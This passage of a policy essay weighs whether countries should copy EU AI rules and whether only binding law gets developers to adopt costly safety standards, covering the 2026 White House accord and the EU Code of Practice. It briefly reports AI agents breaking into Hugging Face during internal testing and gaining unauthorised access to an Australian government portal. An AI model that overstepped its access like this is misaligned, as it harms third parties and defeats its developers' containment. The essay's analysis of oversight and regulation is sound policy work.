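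Who takes part in making the rules can affect which risks they cover. The African Union's AI strategy of 2024 treats environmental harm as one of four main types of risk, and mentions electronic waste and the threat data centres pose to water supplies. Okolo and Raji connect this concern about the environment to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. Another type is risks to African values, such as the erosion of indigenous knowledge. A country that copied the AI Act's list of high-risk uses would not get rules designed for either type of risk.

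The argument from cost comes mainly from ITIF, whose Center for Data Innovation published a paper by Ayesha Bhatti in January 2026. She urges countries in the Global South not to adopt EU-style AI rules wholesale, but most of her evidence concerns the GDPR. One of her complaints is that countries copy the law without getting the benefit. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers "essentially equivalent" to its own. India, Kenya and South Africa had all passed GDPR-style laws, but the EU had not given any of them this status when the paper appeared. But ITIF also cites a study in which countries with this status increased their digital trade by up to 14%, which suggests that copying an EU law can increase trade if the EU recognises the copy.

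Another complaint is that foreign companies profit from the demand for compliance. After Brazil adopted its own GDPR-style law, a market developed there for technology that protects personal data. In 2021 that market had 17 Western suppliers and only four Brazilian ones.

The large cost figures are much weaker evidence about AI rules. ITIF cites a study that found restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR took effect only in 2018. It restricts transfers of personal data but doesn't require companies to store the data in Europe. Another study found that the GDPR caused European firms to cut their data storage by 26% relative to American firms. Neither figure measures the cost of an AI law, and one modelled on Europe's could be cheaper or more expensive.

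### Less regulation or a greater say

Okolo and Raji object largely to who wrote the AI Act, while ITIF thinks that the EU's cautious approach discourages innovation wherever a country adopts it. If Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia had helped to write an equally strict Act, much of Okolo and Raji's complaint would be answered, but ITIF would still object. ITIF would have less to object to if the EU cut the Act down to a few light duties without consulting anyone, though Okolo and Raji could still ask why Europeans alone had decided.

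Their recommendations differ accordingly. ITIF wants flexible rules and regional cooperation, and offers APEC's voluntary privacy arrangements as a model. The United States and Japan take part in these arrangements, so if Kenya followed this advice, it would also be using a foreign template, though a less demanding one. Okolo and Raji want rotating leadership in international forums, a larger role in writing technical standards and money for officials to attend meetings. They don't want weak rules, and they criticise a Nigerian AI bill for not sorting risks into levels and for lacking detailed legal and technical requirements.

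### Who would do the comparing?

To choose well among foreign rules, a government needs staff who can find out how a rule worked abroad and judge how it would work at home. Many governments don't have them. Kenya's data protection authority reported a 76% gap between the resources it needed and those it had. Egypt passed a data protection law in 2020 and still had no authority to enforce it two years later. A government that can't staff a regulator will probably also struggle to compare the AI laws of several other countries.

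Supporters of free choice can reply that copying a complete foreign law doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to enforce it. ITIF reports that Cape Verde's data protection authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 but imposed no fines. A country's own policies can fail for the same reason. Guatemala's 2018 national cybersecurity strategy has run into trouble for lack of money, infrastructure and political will. Weak capacity is therefore a reason to prefer simple rules, whether foreign or domestic.

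States can also share the work. Okolo and Raji propose regional hubs for AI policy in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, along with research centres and fellowships to train officials. The organisation AI Safety Asia already trains civil servants. Turobov and colleagues suggest that governments adopt standards from the regions with the most experience in a field, such as Africa and Southeast Asia for AI in farming.

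Pooling should help more with choosing rules than with enforcing them. One good regional assessment of the AI Act could serve every member state, but each state still needs its own inspectors. Training also takes years, so it would do little for a government whose parliament is already debating an AI bill.

### Small states and large developers

A developer that dislikes a rule unique to Guatemala can stop selling there, since it would lose few sales. If Guatemala used the EU's rule, the developer would probably already have a compliant product. A small state can therefore make compliance more likely by copying, but it gives up control over what the rule requires. If it writes its own rule, it may find that no large developer will comply, and it would face any American opposition to foreign digital rules alone.

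Differing national rules burden exporters in poor countries too. ITIF warns that conflicting privacy laws make firms less likely to operate globally, which is in tension with its advice that countries should choose their own approach. It proposes connecting the different laws. For example, APEC's privacy scheme for businesses gives companies a common set of commitments for moving data between countries whose laws differ.

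States can also bargain as a region. ASEAN cooperates with the United States, China and India on AI without committing to any of them. Turobov and colleagues argue that its market and location are too important for the major powers to ignore, so they have to engage on ASEAN's terms. This influence has not been tested on AI developers. ASEAN's guide to AI governance is voluntary, so no company has had to choose between following it and leaving the region.

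A binding rule for ASEAN's 670 million people would be a better test, but its members would have to give up some of their freedom to choose. Laos would probably have less influence on the text than Indonesia, but it would still have more than it has in Brussels, because ASEAN decides by consensus.

### When a failed trial can't be undone

Countries can learn from a failed rule only if they can repair the damage. If a weak rule lets a discriminatory hiring tool onto the market, the regulator can withdraw the tool, some of the rejected applicants can get compensation, and other countries can avoid the mistake. But nobody can reverse a pandemic that someone starts with help from a model that a weak rule allowed, and the pandemic will spread to other countries.

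A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that five states each try a different rule, and that each rule independently has a 40% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

If the other states can copy the successful rule later, this is far better than a single shared rule with a 40% chance of working. But suppose that failure in any one state would do permanent harm to all five. Every rule then has to work the first time, and the chance of that is

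0.4⁵ ≈ 1%

A shared rule would still have its 40% chance. These numbers are invented, and real differences would be smaller because states borrow from one another, so their rules tend to succeed or fail together. Variety among rules helps with reversible harms but is dangerous with irreversible ones.

Crum makes a related exception, expecting the AI Act's gradual enforcement to prevail unless AI causes "major sudden crises". Turobov and colleagues are more hopeful about learning in a crisis. They argue that COVID-19 compressed about a decade of policy development into two or three years, because governments adopted AI tools quickly and wrote the rules afterwards. This suggests governments can learn fast under pressure. But AI was part of the response to that emergency rather than its cause, and rules written afterwards can't undo a permanent harm.

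Defenders of free choice can answer that a shared rule is dangerous too, because if it is wrong, it fails everywhere at once. They could also accept a common minimum for the few irreversible harms and let states experiment with rules for the rest. This is compatible with experimentalism, which already assumes some shared goals. The minimum would protect people only if every state with a capable developer followed it, including states that would rather not.

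## The view that only binding rules secure adoption

A developer that holds back a new model for two months of safety tests pays for the tests and loses two months of sales. If the tests prevent a disaster, its competitors benefit too, even if they tested nothing. People who think that only binding rules will get costly safety standards widely adopted point to this imbalance. They expect developers to refuse many standards, foreign or domestic, that the developers themselves think are good.

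### A game with two developers

Suppose a British institute publishes a demanding set of safety tests, and two American developers, A and B, each decide whether to adopt it. Adopting costs the adopter 3. Each adoption gives both developers a benefit of 2, because an accident at either company would drive customers away from both. If both adopt, each receives 4 and pays 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one adopts, it receives 2 and pays 3, for a net loss of 1, while the other receives 2 and pays nothing.

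| Payoffs (A, B) | B adopts | B refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A adopts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A refuses | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by refusing, whatever B does. If B adopts, A gets 2 instead of 1, and if B refuses, A gets 0 instead of −1. B is in the same position, so both refuse and get 0, although each would get 1 if both adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. More research on the tests wouldn't help, because both developers already know that the tests are worth having.

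A government can change the result by penalising refusal. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the developer pays it. Refusing gains a developer 1 whether or not the other adopts, so an expected penalty above 1 always makes adopting the better choice. Both developers then adopt, each gets 1, and neither pays the penalty. If a regulator fines one refuser in twenty, a fine of 10 has an expected value of 0.5, which is too low. Fining one in five raises the expected value to 2, which is enough.

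The problem remains with more developers. If there were ten and all of them adopted, each would get 17 (ten benefits of 2, minus 3), but a developer that refused while the others adopted would get 18.

These payoffs are for running the tests. A developer gives up almost nothing by promising to run them, so a pledge is weak evidence of which choice it has made.

Two developers might both adopt a standard without a penalty for refusing if they faced the same choice every year. Each could adopt for as long as the other did, so refusing would gain a developer 1 this year but lose it 1 in every later year. This works only if each can reliably check what the other did and both expect the rivalry to last. A developer that thinks next year's model will decide the race has little reason to worry about losses after that.

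### Governments face a similar choice

A government that requires expensive tests may lose investment to one that doesn't, while both countries benefit from the extra safety, so each has a reason to leave the tests to the other. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) examines this kind of competition, in which governments use their rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to promote national interests, and companies respond strategically, sometimes by trying to capture the rules.

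Lancieri argues that governments and companies have to trade off two risks. One is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves its work to wherever the rules suit it best. The other is fragmentation, in which companies face many different sets of rules. A common rule would reduce both, and Lancieri thinks clubs of countries with similar interests may push for one. But he expects countries' differing interests and the high stakes to hinder this and push countries towards isolation.

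Penalties are harder to impose on states than on companies, because no government has authority over states. Members of a club of states could punish one another, for example by restricting trade, but a company could still move to a country outside the club.

A state's exposure to arbitrage depends on what its rule covers. A developer that moves its offices from Paris to Texas must still follow a rule on products sold in France, but it may escape a rule on how it trains and tests models if that rule applies only to work done in France. Many of the most important safety standards cover training and testing. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A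 rule that covered only products on sale would not yet have applied to that model.

### The White House accord and its critics

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors ensure that the company fixes any problems.

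Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. It also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or require companies to publish audit results.

MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that two Australian law professors criticised the accord in comments to the BBC. Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney called it "deeply unimpressive" and objected that the companies decide what safety means. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne feared that companies policing themselves might adopt "only minimal safeguards". According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, objected that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or offer a way to measure them.

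A former negotiator at CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, makes the criticism closest to the two-developer game. By law, CFIUS may make an agreement with a company only if it can verify, monitor and enforce it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the negotiator complains that nothing in the accord changes the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. In the terms of the game, the signatories promised to adopt, but their payoffs barely changed. The accord also uses "should" for the companies' implementation of the four layers, where a government lawyer would have insisted on "shall".

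### Developers who ask for a law

Some developers themselves want binding rules. Three weeks before the accord, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for common tests, independent assessment and compulsory incident reports. This reversed OpenAI's earlier resistance to regulation, as NDTV reports in *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Nautilus reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argued in September that regulating every frontier developer based in the United States was the most effective way to slow development until safeguards caught up.

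These requests may be sincere. In the game, a developer that adopts alone loses 1, but it gains 1 if a law makes both developers adopt. It can therefore want the law even though it won't adopt alone.

A large company may also want binding rules because they can drive out smaller rivals. Suppose that the tests cost a smaller rival 6 instead of 3. If everyone has to adopt, the rival ends up with −2 and may leave the market, which leaves the larger company with one fewer competitor. When Amodei also asked for a limited exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that it could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI, arguing that companies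 that ask for regulation usually have a particular kind in mind.

Lehane wants the rules to cover only the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, which partly answers the charge. Start-ups far from the frontier would pay nothing. But a company about to reach the frontier would still have to budget for compliance, so even a well-meant law could give established developers some protection.

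### The shadow of hierarchy

Companies may follow a voluntary code that has no penalties of its own if they expect a law if the code fails and would like that law even less. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the state's power to give orders.

The threat of a law works only if it depends on what the companies do. If Congress will pass a law anyway, or will never pass one, refusing the code changes nothing. The number of companies matters too. If the law would leave each developer 4 worse off than the code would, and one refusal among two developers raises the chance of a law by 50 percentage points, the expected loss from refusing is 2, which is more than the 1 it gains. With twenty developers, one refusal might raise the chance by only 5 points, for an expected loss of 0.2, so each would refuse and rely on the others to prevent the law. Frontier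 AI has few developers, so the threat is more useful there than in most industries.

The law behind the EU's Code of Practice already applies to each company separately, so the code doesn't have this weakness. In *The Week in AI Governance*, the blogger thezvi thought that signing the code's safety chapter considerably strengthened the companies' commitments, partly because it introduced a way to enforce them.

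In the United States, the threat of binding rules was weak for most of 2026. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) describes how a few last-minute calls in May were enough to stop an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory authority. In June, Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days, and which expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

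The threat of legislation has grown since the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both parties have members who support compulsory safety frameworks for frontier developers, though Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The president can veto a bill, and an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects those votes to be hard to get without weakening the rules. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need eleven Republican senators to override a veto, even if every Democrat voted for it.

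On 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Companies that had come to fear a law more would be expected to set such deadlines, but companies that meant to keep the accord all along would also have needed them, so the agreement is weak evidence for the view that only binding rules secure adoption.

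Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) welcomed the June order's rejection of licensing. But in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he warned that voluntary reviews could become compulsory in practice, favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

### When the law requires the wrong thing

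A penalty makes developers follow a bad rule as readily as a good one. Suppose a law requires two developers to run safety tests, and each developer's tests cost it 3 but benefit both developers by only 0.5 each. Refusing gains a developer 2.5, so an expected penalty of 3 is enough to make both adopt. Each ends up with 0.5 + 0.5 − 3 = −2, which is worse than the 0 it would have had without the law. Developers would probably not have adopted such a poor standard voluntarily.

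The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily an early rule can fail to cover the problem it was meant to address. Two members of Congress introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast explains, and the breach met neither condition.

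A penalty can also be too small. The bill sets a maximum of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system that earns $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day, so its owner might lose less by paying the fine than by switching the system off. EU fines can reach 3% of a company's revenue, which would be $600 million for a company earning $20 billion a year. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts that 3% maximum with the accord's lack of legal force.

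Legislators can require a process instead of specifying a test. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent audits may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. But a developer could satisfy such a duty by hiring a lenient auditor, so the law would also need rules about auditors. The American AI Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would have the National Security Agency examine each new model for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers before release, normally within 30 days. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government.

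### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

A law has little force against a foreign developer with no offices or assets in the country. If the developer won't pay a fine, the government can only shut it out of the market, so the most the developer can lose is its profits there. A developer that gains 1 by not complying would give up a market worth 0.1 to it but would comply to keep one worth 5. The force of binding rules against such developers therefore depends on market size, as the Brussels effect does.

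The developer's home government has much more power, because it can also control how the company trains and tests models. Other countries therefore depend heavily on Washington. Fladgate recounts that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Australia can punish a break-in or restrict sales, but it has little control over how an American company contains its agents. When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in New York in September for "a single set of global principles and standards", Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected any pre-emptive regulation, according to MercoPress.

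This objection shows that there may be no government both willing and able to impose the penalty, though it does not refute the game itself.

### Standards that pay for themselves

If customers reward adoption with extra sales worth 1.5, the net cost of adopting falls from 3 to 1.5, and a lone adopter gains 0.5 instead of losing 1. Each developer then does better by adopting, whether or not the other does, so no penalty is needed.

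Fladgate reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Lehane wants a law, but he also argues that technical leadership will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to use it. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, although no American licensing rule required it to. A developer with exactly the payoffs in the table would have released the model.

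But customers can reward developers only for safety practices they can observe. A hospital may notice that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but it can't tell if the developer skipped testing whether the chatbot would help someone make biological weapons. Published audits would give customers some of this information, which makes their absence from the accord more serious.

Adopting a standard can also save a developer money by lowering its liability, since a developer that tests carefully may face fewer lawsuits. On the day of the accord, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Nautilus. But this only partly supports the case for free choice, because courts impose liability. A developer that adopts a standard to avoid damages is still responding to binding law, though that law doesn't mention the standard.

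### Which standards fit the game

The game fits standards that are expensive, that mostly protect people other than the adopter, and that customers can't easily check.

| Standard | Who gains when one developer adopts it | Fit with the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaying a release to test for help with weapons | Mostly the public and other developers | Good |
| Containing agents during internal tests | Mostly outsiders, unless the developer is liable for break-ins | Good where liability is low |
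| Protecting model weights from theft | The developer and the public | Partial |
| A certified AI management system | The developer, if customers ask for the certificate | Poor |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Users, at almost no cost to the developer | Poor |
| A common format for incident reports | Everyone who uses the same format | Poor, because the difficulty is agreeing on one |

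It is hard to say whether developers would adequately protect model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training, without binding rules. A developer whose weights are stolen loses much of its lead, so it has good reason to pay for security. But it has less reason to consider the harm that a thief could do to everyone else, and may spend too little. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, and suggests that Congress could require the companies to fix this before they train more powerful models.

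## Why developers take up foreign standards

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing was voluntary, but the AI Act binds these companies whether they sign or not. It is therefore hard to tell from the public list of signatories whether they would have adopted this foreign standard if the Act didn't exist.

### What a signature saves

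A provider that doesn't sign the Code has more paperwork, because it must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's own measures with those in the Code, so a company that refuses the Code may still have to study it closely. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

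A company can also withdraw its signature at any time, and if the Code changes, the Commission will invite it to sign the new version. The AI Office also said it would not necessarily treat a signatory as in breach if it needed time to implement everything. A company that means to comply with the Act anyway therefore has good reason to sign even if it dislikes the Code, so its signature mostly shows that it found signing the easier way to comply.

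Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is overstated, since Meta refused to sign and still does business in Europe.

The Code can become more demanding after a company has signed. Signatories discuss it with the AI Office in a taskforce, and *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes the July 2026 meeting. The AI Office said that data on how people use a model after release can feed into the developer's risk assessment. It also said that developers could rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances. These clauses let a developer argue that a risky model adds little danger because similar models are already available. Despite this stricter reading, the large American signatories were still on the Commission's list in September.

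### Who signed and who refused

Some 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including IBM, Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI and the five American companies above. A few small companies were no longer listed, including Accexible, which had still been on the list in April.

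xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it welcomed the promotion of AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". xAI still has to meet the Act's duties on copyright and transparency, and has given up the easier way of proving that it does. A company that only wanted to avoid trouble with the regulator would probably have signed all three chapters. Google did sign all three, while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

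Meta signed none of them. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. But a year later Meta accepted a different voluntary EU code, on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, 2026). More than 180 organisations signed that code, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

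Both codes offer a way to comply with duties that are compulsory anyway, and the maximum fine for breaching either set of duties is the same. The size of the fine therefore can't explain why Meta refused the first code and signed the second. The content might, since Meta objected to what the first code demanded. Timing might also explain it, since Meta refused the first code a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching the duties behind it, but had accepted the second by the day before the labelling duties took effect.

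No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list for the general-purpose Code, and none of the major ones signed the labelling code either. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese commentary on their absence, names Lenovo as the only Chinese company that signed the labelling code. In its account, signing would help the developers sell in Europe, where Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen model into one of its software products, but it might bring them into conflict with Chinese limits on sending the weights of advanced models abroad. If they stayed out, they would face higher compliance costs and lose influence over the rules. The developers themselves may have had simpler reasons, such as waiting to see how strictly the EU would enforce the Act.

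The Act can apply to all of these companies without their signatures. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set covered safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, but a provider can be fined for a false or misleading answer. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests, but the Commission has not named the recipients.

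### Practices older than the Code

Much of the Code's safety chapter is not very foreign to its American signatories. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, nearly two years before the Code. When it signed the Code, Anthropic said that the frameworks the Code requires build on this policy. OpenAI similarly said in *A primer on the EU AI Act* that its own work had helped shape a code based on the industry's best practices. The Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, also said that AI stakeholders had co-designed the Code and that it suited their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

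OpenAI gave a fuller account on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) lists the practices that it considers in line with EU rules:

- It tests models before release and brings in outside experts to look for weaknesses.
- It publishes a "system card" with each major release, which reports the results of its safety tests.
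- It has had a Preparedness Framework, its own frontier safety framework, since 2023.
- It marks AI-generated images with both metadata and a hidden watermark.

The Code may have caused some of the newer practices, but it can't have caused those that already existed when it appeared. OpenAI connects its work on marking other kinds of output, including text, with its commitments under the labelling code. In May 2026 it also published a separate document explaining how its practices match the new laws. The account doesn't mention copyright, the subject on which xAI refused to sign.

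OpenAI wrote this for European readers just before enforcement, when it had good reason to appear well prepared. But it claims to have had the main practices for years, and the dates of its earlier publications confirm this for the Preparedness Framework and the system cards.

A law can still matter to a company that already meets its requirements, because the law makes it harder for the company to stop. In 2026 Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raised the concern that other developers would use this as an excuse to weaken theirs. Developers can't revise the AI Act as they can their own policies.

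### A hundred companies out of three thousand

Frontier developers are few and unusual, so it helps to look at ordinary companies too. The largest dataset on them was compiled by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news and information company's charitable arm, from the public statements about AI of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Foundation and UNESCO, reports that 13% of these companies say they align their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, and that 53% of this group cite the AI Act. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports the Foundation's finding that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU.

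The Foundation presents this as evidence of a Brussels effect. The percentages sound large, but each one applies only to the group before it.

| Group | Share of the group before | Number of companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All companies studied | | 2,973 |
| Say they align with a formal AI governance framework | 13% | about 386 |
| Cite the AI Act | 53% | about 205 |
| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | about 96 |

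Roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the sample, are foreign and say they use the Act as a reference. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true number could be anywhere from about 91 to 102. About 34 of these companies (35%) are American.

We also can't tell how much more often European companies cite the Act, because we don't know how many of the 2,973 companies are European. If one in five are, then 109 of 595 European companies cite it (18%), against 96 of 2,378 non-European ones (4%), which would suggest that the Act has little influence outside Europe. If half are, the rates are about 7% and 6%, which would suggest that it has almost as much influence outside Europe as in it. The 47% is compatible with both.

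A citation is also weak evidence of what a company does. Only 12.4% of all the companies report a policy ensuring human oversight of AI systems. But some companies may have copied parts of the Act without mentioning it publicly, and the Foundation's count would not include them.

### Why a foreign address doesn't show free choice

Hajdari begins by stating that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. This assumes that the Act doesn't bind companies headquartered outside the EU, although Hajdari later notes that it does bind those whose systems people use in the EU.

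A foreign company may face some pressure to follow the EU AI Act even if the Act doesn't directly apply to it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) distinguishes four ways the Act can affect companies outside Europe, using South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt as examples.

| Kind of exposure | Example | Would refusing be costly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | A European lender relies on credit scores that a company produces in Nairobi | Yes, a fine |
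| Contractual | A customer in Europe demands audits and test results in its contract | Yes, the contract |
| Market access | European buyers expect evidence of good AI governance before they choose a supplier | Yes, lost sales |
| Supervisory or reputational | An investor or a local regulator asks how a bank controls its AI | Perhaps |

The examples partly follow theirs, and the last column applies the test of what each company would have lost by refusing. None of these companies is based in Europe, but only the last might be adopting the Act with little to lose by refusing. The third case is also ambiguous. If the buyers require evidence of good governance, they are threatening to withhold their business, but if they merely prefer it, the supplier can ignore the preference and compete on price.

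Some of the 96 companies may have no European business and simply find the Act a convenient checklist, but the Foundation's figures don't show how many. According to Hajdari, the Foundation found that foreign interest in the Act was concentrated "where market incentives to align are strongest". Information technology firms make up almost 40% of the foreign companies citing it, and British, Swiss and Norwegian firms about 24%. These companies are the most likely to choose the Act for commercial reasons, but also the most likely to be legally bound by it.

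Companies that cited the EU AI Act's high-risk duties in 2025 could not yet be penalized for breaching them. They still had a legal reason to prepare, because they expected the duties to apply from August 2026.

### Does the model change, or only the documents?

A company that sells in Europe could still treat its customers elsewhere differently. Two writers on the AI Act disagree about how much that would cost. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both arguments.

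Christoph (2026) argues that AI rules are easier to confine to Europe than privacy rules were. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and afterwards it made little sense to keep a weaker system for everyone else. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only its documentation. It can give European customers the full risk assessment and customers elsewhere whatever their own law requires. This is cheap because the company has already paid for the expensive part, training the model.

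Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not to the products that companies build on it. Making a different model for each market would cost too much, so a developer that signs the Code will follow it worldwide.

The two disagree less than it seems, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may eventually require changing the model. The Code's safety chapter covers exactly these models, so the dispute is mainly about whether the EU's demands already affect how developers build them. The answer is mixed across the main duties.

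| Duty under the Act or the Code | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
| --- | --- |
| Technical documents for regulators and business customers | Easily |
| A summary of the training data | No, because it has to be public |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Not if the same model is on sale everywhere |
| Protecting model weights from theft | No, because thieves could use a stolen copy anywhere |
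| Monitoring how people use the model | Yes, with some effort |
| Not releasing a model that is too risky | Yes, by releasing it only elsewhere |

Iradukunda is right about tests and security, which are probably the most important safety measures. But the claim that all safety measures work at the level of the model is too strong. For harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence an election, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. A developer can monitor its European users more closely than its Brazilian ones without changing the model.

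A developer's motives are clearer from how it treats duties it could easily limit to Europe than from how it treats duties it can't, which reveals little. If OpenAI tests whether a model can help with biological weapons because the AI Act requires it, Americans benefit too, but that is because OpenAI has only one model to test, not because it decided to extend European rules to America.

### What companies have kept from Europeans

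Companies do sometimes treat Europe differently, though the best-known cases involve whole products. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back its new Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. It released them there about nine months later. That year Meta also withheld its first Llama models that could process images from people and companies based in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The model files were the same everywhere, and Meta excluded EU users with little more than a paragraph in the licence.

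*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, notes that American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. Its author expects the AI Act to work differently, because running separate systems of AI governance may be too complicated and legally risky. The Llama case suggests that a company doesn't need to run two systems if it is willing to give up some European users.

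Neither Apple nor Meta was reacting mainly to the AI Act, and neither built a safer model for Europeans and a riskier one for everyone else. Building two such models would have been the clearest evidence against Iradukunda. The cases support the narrower point that when a company wants to avoid an EU rule, keeping a product out of Europe can be easier than adapting it. If developers respond to the Code this way, its safety measures will not spread through the products they withhold.

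### Frameworks where no law required them

Frontier safety frameworks are a better test of voluntary adoption because they began to spread when no law required them. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea, and Anthropic was the first developer to use it. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

Most developers that have published safety frameworks are American, so they took the practice from a domestic competitor. Among the few exceptions, Naver, a South Korean internet company, published a framework in June 2024, a month after it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. G42 of the United Arab Emirates followed in February 2025. Neither company was then legally required to publish one, in the EU or at home. Breaking its promise would have embarrassed Naver in front of governments and other developers,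 but Naver would not have been fined or lost access to any market. In the available evidence, these are about the closest examples of developers voluntarily adopting a foreign standard.

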